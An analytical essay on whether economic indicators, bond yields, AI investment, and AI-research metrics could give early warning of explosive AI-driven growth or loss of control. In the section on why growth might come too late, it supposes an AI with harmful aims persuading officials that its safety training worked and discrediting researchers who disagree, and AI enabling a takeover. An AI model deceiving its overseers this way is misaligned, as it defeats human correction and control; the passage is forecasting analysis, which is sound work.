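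### False alarms among twelve indicators

Each indicator has a 5% chance of giving a strong reading even if nothing has changed. With twelve independent indicators, the chance of at least one strong reading is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The more indicators someone checks, the more likely one of them is to look unusual by chance, which is known as the multiple-testing problem. The number of indicators in each category is therefore more informative than a single strong reading.

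| Category | Average number by chance | Number on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 |
| Mild | 1.8 | 4 |
| Neutral | 7.2 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 |

This looks significant at first. Two or more strong readings would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and six or more mild or strong readings only about 2% of the time.

But the indicators aren't independent. Output growth and labour productivity growth use much of the same data, electricity is part of total energy use, and software appears in two of the shares. This overlap makes a single strong reading more meaningful, but a cluster of mild or strong readings less so. Suppose the twelve indicators were really four independent groups of three identical indicators. The chance of at least one strong reading would fall from 46% to 19%, because there would be only four independent opportunities to get one. The chance of six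 or more mild or strong readings would rise from 2% to 18%, because each random fluctuation would move three indicators together.

The choice of 2010 matters even more. Suppose the capital share was already rising by 0.3 points a year before 2010 and kept rising at that rate. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, anything more than 2.5 points above the 2010 level would count as strong, so the indicator would pass easily without any acceleration. If an old upward trend rises each year by more than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, it is more likely than not to produce a strong reading by 2026.

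Both strong readings on 1 July seem to be of this kind, since Stanford's notes describe the capital share and the software and research share as continuing their historical trends. Nordhaus considered much the same rise in the capital share to be weak evidence for a singularity a century away.

Stanford's researchers made this choice on purpose. They count a trend's persistence as evidence, and they wanted an indicator that had been falling before 2019 to recover properly before it could count in favour of a transformation. This is reasonable for judging whether the economy has become more like an automated one since 2010, but much less suitable for finding out whether the change has sped up since generative AI arrived. To test for that, researchers should continue the old trend in the simulations and check whether the new data rise above it, though extrapolating the trend would add uncertainty.

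Two of the indicators give strong readings, and four of the other ten give mild ones. Ten independent indicators would give at least four mild or strong readings by chance about 12% of the time, and correlation among them would make that more likely.

Checking every month adds to the problem. If readings a year apart were independent, a single indicator would have a 40% probability of turning strong by chance at least once in ten years. With twelve independent indicators, at least one false alarm in that time would be almost certain. A stricter cut-off would help, but each of the twelve would need one near the 99.6th percentile to keep the chance of any false alarm at a single check to 5%. About 23 years of data can't reliably show where that percentile is, and output growth would have to reach almost 6% to pass it.

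### Other reasons for the indicators to rise

Even a real rise in the capital share may not come from automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's objection that much of the measured increase comes from housing and markups (the amount by which firms' prices exceed their costs), not productive capital. For example, if a firm pays its workers $60 out of $100 in revenue and then gains the power to charge $110 for the same output, labour's share falls from 60% to about 55% without any automation.

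Housing can't explain the whole rise, because Nordhaus found that it was almost as fast in nonfarm businesses, whose figures exclude owner-occupied homes. Markups are harder to rule out, especially when a few chip companies are earning very large profits.

*Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* points out that cheaper machines, the usual explanation for labour's falling share, shouldn't reduce that share if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is around 1 or lower, as most studies find. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* describes an argument by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI will make it easier to replace workers. If so, the capital share could rise in the future for a different reason than it did in the past.

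The information-capital indicators can give false alarms. Information equipment's share of business equipment was last this high in the early 2000s, after an investment boom that didn't lead to a singularity. These shares also use current prices, so if AI companies bid up the price of chips, the value of existing chips may rise too, and information equipment's share would rise without any extra computing power. Software's share of software and research can rise simply because firms spend less on research.

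Energy use is measured in physical units, so it doesn't depend on price indexes or the weights in GDP. But electricity generation also increases when people replace petrol cars and gas boilers with electric ones. That can reduce total energy use, because electric motors and heat pumps need less energy for the same output. The July readings, with electricity slightly up and primary energy unchanged, could therefore reflect electrification as easily as AI. Computing could also grow explosively without a matching rise in energy use. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer.

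Combining indicators helps because each of these other causes moves only some of them. Higher markups raise the capital share but not productivity. Shedding spare workers raises output per hour but needs no new information capital. A boom in data centres raises information capital and perhaps electricity use, even if they never replace many workers. Only broad automation should raise productivity growth, the capital share and the network-adjusted capital shares together, and keep raising them.

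On 1 July the ordinary capital share was high, but productivity growth was not, and the network-adjusted share in electronics was flat or falling. The neutral productivity reading isn't very reassuring, because growth in the first decade of Nordhaus's simulation rises too little to stand out from the noise. The network-adjusted share is more informative. In a one-product economy like the simulation's, it equals the ordinary capital share, so the two should rise together. They haven't in the United States, which suggests that the capital share is rising for some reason other than machines becoming able to build machines.

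## Interest rates and investment as forward-looking signals

Most of the statistics in Stanford's tracker record what the economy has already produced or earned. The real interest rate, which the tracker rated as mild evidence in July, depends more on what people expect. If investors became convinced in 2027 that growth would reach 20% a year in 2042, long-term interest rates could rise in 2027. Investment also depends on expectations, because a company has to pay for a data centre before selling anything from it.

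### Why expecting to be richer raises interest rates

An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If nearly everyone wants to borrow, interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

The size of the rise follows from one person's choice. Suppose someone consumes c₀ this year and expects to consume c₁ next year. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−θ), so it falls by about θ% when consumption rises by 1%. The person also discounts next year at a rate ρ, simply because it is later. Lending a dollar at a real interest rate r is just worthwhile if the dollar given up now is worth as much as the repayment:

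c₀^(−θ) = e^(r − ρ) × c₁^(−θ)

If consumption grows at a rate g, then c₁ = c₀e^g, and taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + θg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1, and consumption grows as fast as output. If growth is 2% for 15 years and then 20% for 15 years, the short-term real rate is 3% and then 21%. Ignoring risk, a long-term yield is the average of the short-term rates over the bond's life, so a 30-year bond would yield 12% from the start. A 20-year bond would yield 7.5% and a 10-year bond only 3%, so comparing maturities would also show when investors expected growth to take off.

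### Doubtful investors and frightened ones

Real investors would not be certain, and doubt weakens the signal more than one might expect. In the example, the promise of a dollar in 30 years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%, but 3 cents if it explodes. A bond's price is the probability-weighted average of these values, so most of it comes from the futures in which people stay relatively poor.

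| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real yield | Simple average of 3% and 12%, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people value a future repayment less if they may not be alive to spend it. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years makes a bond that repays in 30 years worth 10% less, which adds 0.35 percentage points to its yield. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds 0.33 points, so an observer who saw yields rise by a third of a point could not tell which possibility had caused it. Fear of a disaster that would leave people alive but poorer lowers rates, because they would badly need the money from a safe bond.

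### The evidence from past growth

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to infer what investors believe about AI. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect available information. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so the paper concludes that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

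The argument depends on real rates responding to expected growth, but earlier studies had found only a weak or negative link. Researchers usually estimate real rates by subtracting a guess about future inflation from ordinary interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, avoided this by using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found a similar link using professional forecasters' predictions of long-term inflation in 89 countries.

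The bond evidence is limited, even though it covers four countries and three horizons. The American data run from 1999 to 2022, so they contain only about four 20-year periods, which overlap almost completely. None of the four countries' records includes growth close to 30% a year, the level Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well.

According to the July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper again links real rates to both expected and actual growth across countries, but its appendix lists models in which faster growth would leave real yields flat or lower them. In one model, people are short-sighted. In another, new goods keep appearing, as in Trammell's examples, so extra money stays valuable even to rich people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI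 raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

### Bond yields when new AI models come out

Andrews and Farboodi tested how investors react to AI news. They tracked US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. The Ramsey rule implies that long-term yields should rise if a release makes investors think explosive growth or extinction is more likely. Instead, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

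Bond yields change for many reasons, so the researchers repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they found that random dates would produce a change this extreme about 4% of the time using a window of 15 trading days either side of a release. With 30 days either side, the figure was 13%, which is not statistically significant.

They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. Forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17 releases, and the fall was significant for both window lengths. Leaving out any single release made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three could make the result insignificant.

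So bond investors do seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the simple rule. Taken literally, a standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that comes to about 1.5 points, which would wipe out most of the growth people normally expect. Alternatively, investors could have become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of unlimited abundance. But their estimate of the yearly chance of such an extreme outcome would have had to fall by about three percentage points in total, so it must have been at least that high in 2022. Neither explanation is easy to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several others:

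- Caleb Maresca suggests that AI's gains may go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving determines bond yields expect to lose income.
- Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy people wealthier. They save much of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down.
- Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases.

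Daniel Björkegren, building on an earlier version of the study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That would fit the first two explanations, because closed models probably leave more of the gains with a few companies' shareholders.

### Would faster growth raise real rates at all?

The equations in the 2017 draft of Nordhaus's singularity paper imply that the return on capital and real interest rates rise as growth accelerates. Nordhaus writes in the same draft that both fall to zero, in which case high rates would be the wrong signal to watch for.

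In that model, the return on an extra dollar of capital, before depreciation, is αY/K, the capital share multiplied by output per unit of capital. Both factors rise as machines take over, so the return rises too. The table applies this formula to the simulated economy, assuming that people save 20% of output and machines don't wear out.

| Year of the simulation | GDP growth | Return on capital |
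|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 8% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 14% |
| 40 | 12.8% | 31% |
| 60 | 25.8% | 87% |

Returns on capital fall to zero if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, because each new machine then has fewer workers to complement it. Nordhaus notes that John Maynard Keynes was describing this case when he imagined abundant capital earning almost nothing. But in this case growth fades instead of accelerating.

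A high return on capital still doesn't guarantee a high rate on safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of Maresca's paper, which models an economy where growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, suggests that interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough, as households race to accumulate wealth before AI arrives.

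If machines can replace workers, the return on capital should rise. Safe interest rates also depend on who expects to benefit and how much risk people face. If most people expect to share in the growth, they save less and safe rates rise. If people who don't own shares expect to lose their wages, they may save more, which would push safe rates down.

Federal Reserve officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise rates, because companies will borrow to invest and households will save less as they anticipate higher wages. Kevin Warsh, the chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower. The direction depends largely on whether people start spending the gains from AI before the economy can produce them.

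### Real yields in 2026 and what explains them

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.7% in May 2026. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, that yield corresponds to growth of 1.7% a year for the next 30 years, which is too low to include explosive growth.

But nobody knows ρ and θ precisely enough to rely on that calculation. If ordinary growth and impatience explain 2.5 points of the yield, the other 0.2 points would imply a 6% chance of the explosion in the earlier example. If they explain only 2 points, the chance would be 20%. Changes in yields should be more informative than their level, because ρ and θ probably don't change much from year to year.

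Real rates have risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, examine the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. People usually attribute the rise to growing government debt or hopes for AI.

To test these explanations, Christensen and Rudebusch made daily estimates of the natural rate from bond prices, using four models. They then added up the changes in these estimates within three-day windows around each kind of news, up to September 2025. The table starts from each estimate's lowest point, in 2020 or 2021, and gives the average across the four models.

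| Days counted | Change in the natural rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 |
| Around 52 pieces of news about taxes, spending and debt | +0.23 |
| Around 26 AI release dates | −0.28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 |

News about government debt accounts for about a fifth of the rise, but the effect isn't statistically significant. AI news and monetary policy news both coincided with falls. The timing also counts against AI as an explanation, since most of the rise happened between 2021 and 2023 and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

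This supports Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields fall around AI releases, and its much shorter windows are less likely to pick up unrelated news. It isn't independent confirmation, because it uses their list of release dates. Yields on ten-year inflation-linked bonds fell by almost one percentage point in total during the AI windows, over three times as much as the natural rate did. Most of that fall must therefore come from investors demanding less extra yield for risk and for holding bonds that are harder to sell, rather than from investors expecting lower real rates.

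Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Investors may learn about AI gradually, from company results and everyday use, in which case looking only at release dates would miss most of the effect. The natural rate also seems to have risen in many countries, so the cause could be global, such as weaker trade and financial links between them. Haver Analytics, a data provider, finds that market estimates of where interest rates will settle have been rising in Europe and Australia. An AI boom centred on a few American companies would not obviously raise those estimates.

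### What AI companies' spending implies

Corporate investment gives a more optimistic picture than bond yields. Wachter and Wachter study Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The five companies are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI equipment must have become for this spending to pay off.

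They assume that the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If spending in 2022 just replaced what wore out, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. When productivity rises by a factor B, the most profitable amount of equipment rises by the same factor. The companies then have to replace a year's wear on the old stock, buy the additional equipment, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock. From 2024 to 2027, that costs

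620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B)

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion total gives a B of about 2.7, so the spending makes sense if AI equipment has become about 2.7 times as productive. Applying the same method to 2024–26 alone gives a factor of about 2.0, so the result depends heavily on money that companies have not yet spent.

One such jump would raise GDP by only about 5%, because the AI sector starts small. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

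| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Equivalent yearly growth, 2024–30 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.6% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 6.8% | 39% |

They call the last row a "singularity", although its growth rate is far below Nordhaus's 20%. The 50% chances are also an assumption, chosen to represent maximum uncertainty in line with the wide range of industry forecasts. The spending itself supports only the first row, and only if the companies are right.

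The five companies could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter cite the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Telecommunications investment peaked then at about 1.5% of US GDP, while the five companies' spending is on course to reach 2.4% in 2026. They may also be building for the same customers, with expected market shares that add up to more than 100%. A surge in investment reflects what a few executives believe, or what they fear their rivals will do.

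The model also helps explain how bond yields can stay moderate while investment is heavy. If investors have fairly typical risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three points once AI dominates the economy. Investors expect to be richer, but they don't know whether the next jump will come, so they still want safe assets. Better government finances could also offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in bond yields.

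### Whether markets would see it first

Anyone sure that explosive growth was coming would have a strong reason to bet on it. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.7% to 12%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose 94% of its value, and people who had bet against it would make a large profit. Their bets would push yields up before growth changed. But they might have to wait years for other investors to agree. They would also need the money less if everyone was getting rich, and it would be worthless if humanity went extinct.

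Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, points out that real rates rose during the last productivity boom, in the 1990s, from a higher starting point than today's. This offers some support for watching real rates, although a rise during a boom doesn't show that investors anticipated it. Klein argues that a new technology's effect on rates depends on how it changes returns on investment and demand for capital.

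Markets therefore aren't a reliable first warning of a singularity. A 10% chance of explosive growth would add about a third of a percentage point to long-term yields, which have recently risen by three times that for reasons nobody has established. A 50% chance would add about two points, a rise that would be hard to miss. The clearest warning would be a large rise in 20- and 30-year real yields while short-term yields stayed low and investors raised their growth forecasts. The higher forecasts would make fear of extinction or government debt a less likely cause. Not seeing this pattern is only weak reassurance, because growth in Maresca's model reaches 11% while safe rates are close to zero.

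## Whether output would accelerate in time to give a warning

GDP growth would accelerate before some of the events people want warning of, and possibly after others. Growth has to accelerate before it can explode. It would accelerate at roughly the same time as mass unemployment arrived, since in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario growth reaches 15.4% as unemployment reaches 11.9%. But people could lose control of AI before it had raised output much.

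### Why growth might come too late

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would speed up growth and could also bring about the point of no return, but each effect requires certain capabilities and then some delay. He sees no reason to expect the capabilities or the delays to match, so the point of no return could come years before growth accelerates, years after, or at about the same time. He thinks there is a good chance it comes first but doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

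AI might enable a takeover before economic output accelerates. AI can speed up the whole economy only if it is cheaper than workers in a great many jobs, but a political faction might gladly pay $1 million a day for one brilliant adviser. A takeover might also be faster than building factories and developing new products, which takes years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with harmful aims might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the few researchers who disagreed were paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to GDP.

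Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet gross world product still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

### Why growth might come first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano expects weaker AI to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds powerful general AI. In *Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that AI able to produce growth of 50% a year would probably come years, rather than months, before AI able to produce 100%.

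*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online post, objects that AI might be too small a part of the economy to affect GDP much until just before it transformed everything. A reply in the same discussion, apparently from Christiano, responds with arithmetic that assumes AI can replace people perfectly and AI output triples every year. For simplicity, the table holds people's output at 100.

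| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 100.4 | – |
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and ordinary growth in people's output would complete the doubling. The economy therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. If people's output grew by 2% a year, total growth would be about 4.4% in year 2 and 9% in year 3, which gives roughly three years' warning of the one-year doubling.

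The amount of warning depends on how fast AI output grows. If it grew tenfold each year, AI could add 1% to output one year, 11% the next and 100% the year after. Physical computing for AI in the United States has been growing about threefold a year, while Korinek and McKelvey's quality-adjusted measure of AI output grew about 24-fold in 2025. Today's growth could be closer to either rate, depending on how much the improvements in quality are worth to users. Bottlenecks would slow the rise and give more warning.

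### Replies on each side

One objection to Kokotajlo is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that AI that capable could probably also cause a point of no return. Faster growth also requires firms to put the automation to use, while a point of no return may need only one organisation to have it.

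High prices alone wouldn't hold back growth for a decade. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a comparable AI answer has been falling by 94% a year. At that rate, the hourly cost would be $600 after one year and $36 after two, though a lot could go wrong in those two years.

Observers can also watch output in the leading country instead of the whole world. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, this brings the warning forward by almost two years, but it doesn't help if governments keep the best AI secret.

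In the online discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, a commenter translated the colonial precedent into a modern scenario in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and an observer accepts only at the end that growth has changed. Those doublings imply growth of 4.7% and 10.4% a year. If growth started from 2%, a comparison of five-year averages would probably detect the change during the first doubling, more than a decade before the commenter's observer does. But better statistics wouldn't answer Kokotajlo's main point. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return had already passed by 1700, the date Kokotajlo chose for when growth first began to look unusual.

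### From a new capability to a published figure

The delay between a new AI capability and a rise in published GDP has several parts. Developers have to train the model. gw (2026) says in *gw's Shortform*, an online comment thread, that outsiders usually estimate the largest training runs take three to four months. The model's price may then have to fall before firms can use it widely. Firms have to adopt the model and reorganise around it, output has to rise enough to stand out from noise, and statisticians have to publish the figures.

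| Step | Rough estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Capability | Three to four months of training, then perhaps two years for a very expensive model to become affordable |
| Adoption | Unfinished after almost four years: in mid-2026, people used AI for about a tenth of the work it could affect |
| Reorganisation | Nearly two decades from the first popular personal computers to the productivity boom of the mid-1990s, including adoption |
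| Output | One year for a jump to about 4.5% growth, but a decade or more for a slow acceleration |
| Publication | A month for the first GDP estimate, but up to four years before economists generally accepted the 1990s boom |

These delays overlap, and AI could shorten them. Before June 2026, coding agents at OpenAI ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But a company that builds AI has unusually willing users and few old systems to replace, so other firms will probably take longer.

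Even the shortest delay could be too long if AI improves as fast as some forecasters expect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The first GDP estimate for all of 2027 would normally not appear until late January 2028. Kokotajlo co-wrote the update, so its forecast isn't independent support for the argument about GDP. The forecast has also changed quickly, since less than three months earlier Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

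### What each side can infer from 2026

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. But US output per hour grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, close to its average since 1947.

This evidence supports Kokotajlo's claim that capability can advance far ahead of output. It doesn't refute Christiano, who expects growth to accelerate before the most powerful AI arrives, not as soon as AI becomes impressive. In the tripling example, too, growth is ordinary in year 1. Economists who expect bottlenecks can also explain the evidence, because proofs and software are a small part of what people buy.

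The next few years should be more informative. If AI that can do all white-collar work arrives by 2028 while growth is still ordinary, Christiano will have been wrong about the event that matters most. If growth instead spends several years between 5% and 10% while AI still can't do much of that work, that will be the kind of warning he predicted. Slow growth combined with slow progress in AI would support neither side.

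### AI's effect on AI research

Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research could give an earlier warning than GDP, because better AI has to exist before firms can use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the study found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

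Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from more computing as well as better methods. If growth in computing doesn't speed up, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing to run experiments. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, then

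research output = √(labour × computing)

With computing held fixed, doubling or tripling research output takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra suggests the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

Outsiders can't properly check these results. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Simpler measures are easier to publish but harder to interpret. Contributors at Anthropic merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, according to METR's *Notes*, but code is only one part of research. OpenAI warns that the tasks AI does worst will increasingly limit progress. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least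 one human intervention.

The acceleration could also be a one-off. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. Progress at Anthropic doubled in speed about a year later. If both speed-ups had the same cause, Anthropic was catching up, and its speed-up isn't evidence that AI has started to accelerate its own development.

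Even a real speed-up may not sustain itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research with fixed computing and a fixed number of human researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both capability (the range of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (how much research it gets out of each chip). A return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the gain. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty around both, and acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations. Better data on efficiency would help most in determining whether acceleration would last.

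Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar view from the Anthropic results. The results led Davidson to think that full automation of AI research is much closer, but that runaway progress afterwards is only moderately more likely, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that capability can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time needed to develop each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. If every generation kept taking months, observers would have a chance to measure each one.

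### Pretraining loss and capability tests

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after its first stage of training and before developers train it for particular tasks. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is always 50%, and 0.51 if p is always 60%.

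*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal loss figures and proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

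That break is much sharper than anything in GDP, but it may be a catch-up effect. gw argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. In that case loss would have fallen quickly for a while, as GDP grew quickly in 2021 during the recovery from the pandemic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

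Loss can also fail to reflect an acceleration. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Someone watching only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

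Capability tests cover both stages. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Yet two years after the 2024 speed-up, output growth is still ordinary. As a predictor of GDP growth, the speed-up was either a false alarm or a signal that comes more than two years ahead, and nobody can yet tell which. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capability is also becoming harder to measure.

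### Computing and revenue

Computing capacity is more closely tied to GDP, because firms need chips to run AI at scale. Worldwide AI capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. This growth is extremely fast, but its rate has been steady rather than accelerating. A further surge could also reflect overbuilding, as happened with fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

Revenue shows that customers value AI enough to pay for it. One company's revenue can jump because customers leave its competitors, so total AI revenue is a better signal. Even total revenue overstates the effect on GDP when firms buy AI instead of something else.

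Spending on AI computing gives a rough idea of how much warning revenue might provide. In the US, this spending was about 0.7% of GDP in 2025 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued and GDP changed little, it would reach 1.7% of GDP in 2026, 4% in 2027 and nearly 10% in 2028. AI would become too large to miss in GDP figures within two or three years, although spending could level off well before then.

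The leads below are judgements based on these delays, since no past singularity exists to test them.

| Measure | Likely lead over GDP growth | Main cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on AI research | Two to ten years | One-off gains, or progress that soon meets a bottleneck |
| Pretraining loss | Slightly less | Catching up after delays, or changes in measurement |
| Capability tests | More than two years so far, if the signal is real | Skills that few customers need |
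| Computing capacity | One to five years | Overbuilding |
| Total AI revenue | One to three years | AI replacing other purchases without raising output |

If AI spreads through the economy much faster than computers did, all these leads will shrink. Stock prices of AI companies may move sooner than revenue. Kokotajlo considers them a significantly better measure than GWP, but they also reflect investors' hopes and fears.

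### Policies that wait for a signal

A short warning is more useful if people have already agreed on what to do. In the 2025 essay on full automation and new goods, Philip Trammell suggests passing laws that take effect only when a statistic passes a set threshold. People who expect AI to make wages collapse might want a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while others think it premature. Both groups might accept payments that start to increase only if capital's share of income passes, say, 80%. Trammell also suggests rules for dangerous AI that apply only once AI reaches a certain capability.

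A warning threshold set at an 80% capital share would rarely give a false alarm, but the warning could come very late. The table compares it with lower thresholds, each defined as a rise in the capital share from its starting level. The second column uses Nordhaus's simulated economy, and the last shows how long the US nonfarm capital share would take to reach each threshold if it kept rising by 0.42 percentage points a year.

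| Line | Growth when the simulated economy crosses it | Crossed by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario? | Years until the existing US trend crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5 points | 5.8% (year 7) | Yes | 12 |
| Rise of 10 points | 6.7% (year 14) | Yes | 24 |
| Rise of 15 points | 7.8% (year 20) | Just short | 36 |
| Capital share of 80% | About 23% (year 57) | No | 78 |

A 5-point threshold would trigger the policy early in the simulation, but the existing trend would also trigger it in 12 years, even without any acceleration. The 80% threshold avoids that problem but would miss the extreme scenario.

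The right line depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the change is real, L the loss from waiting if it is, and F the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + L)

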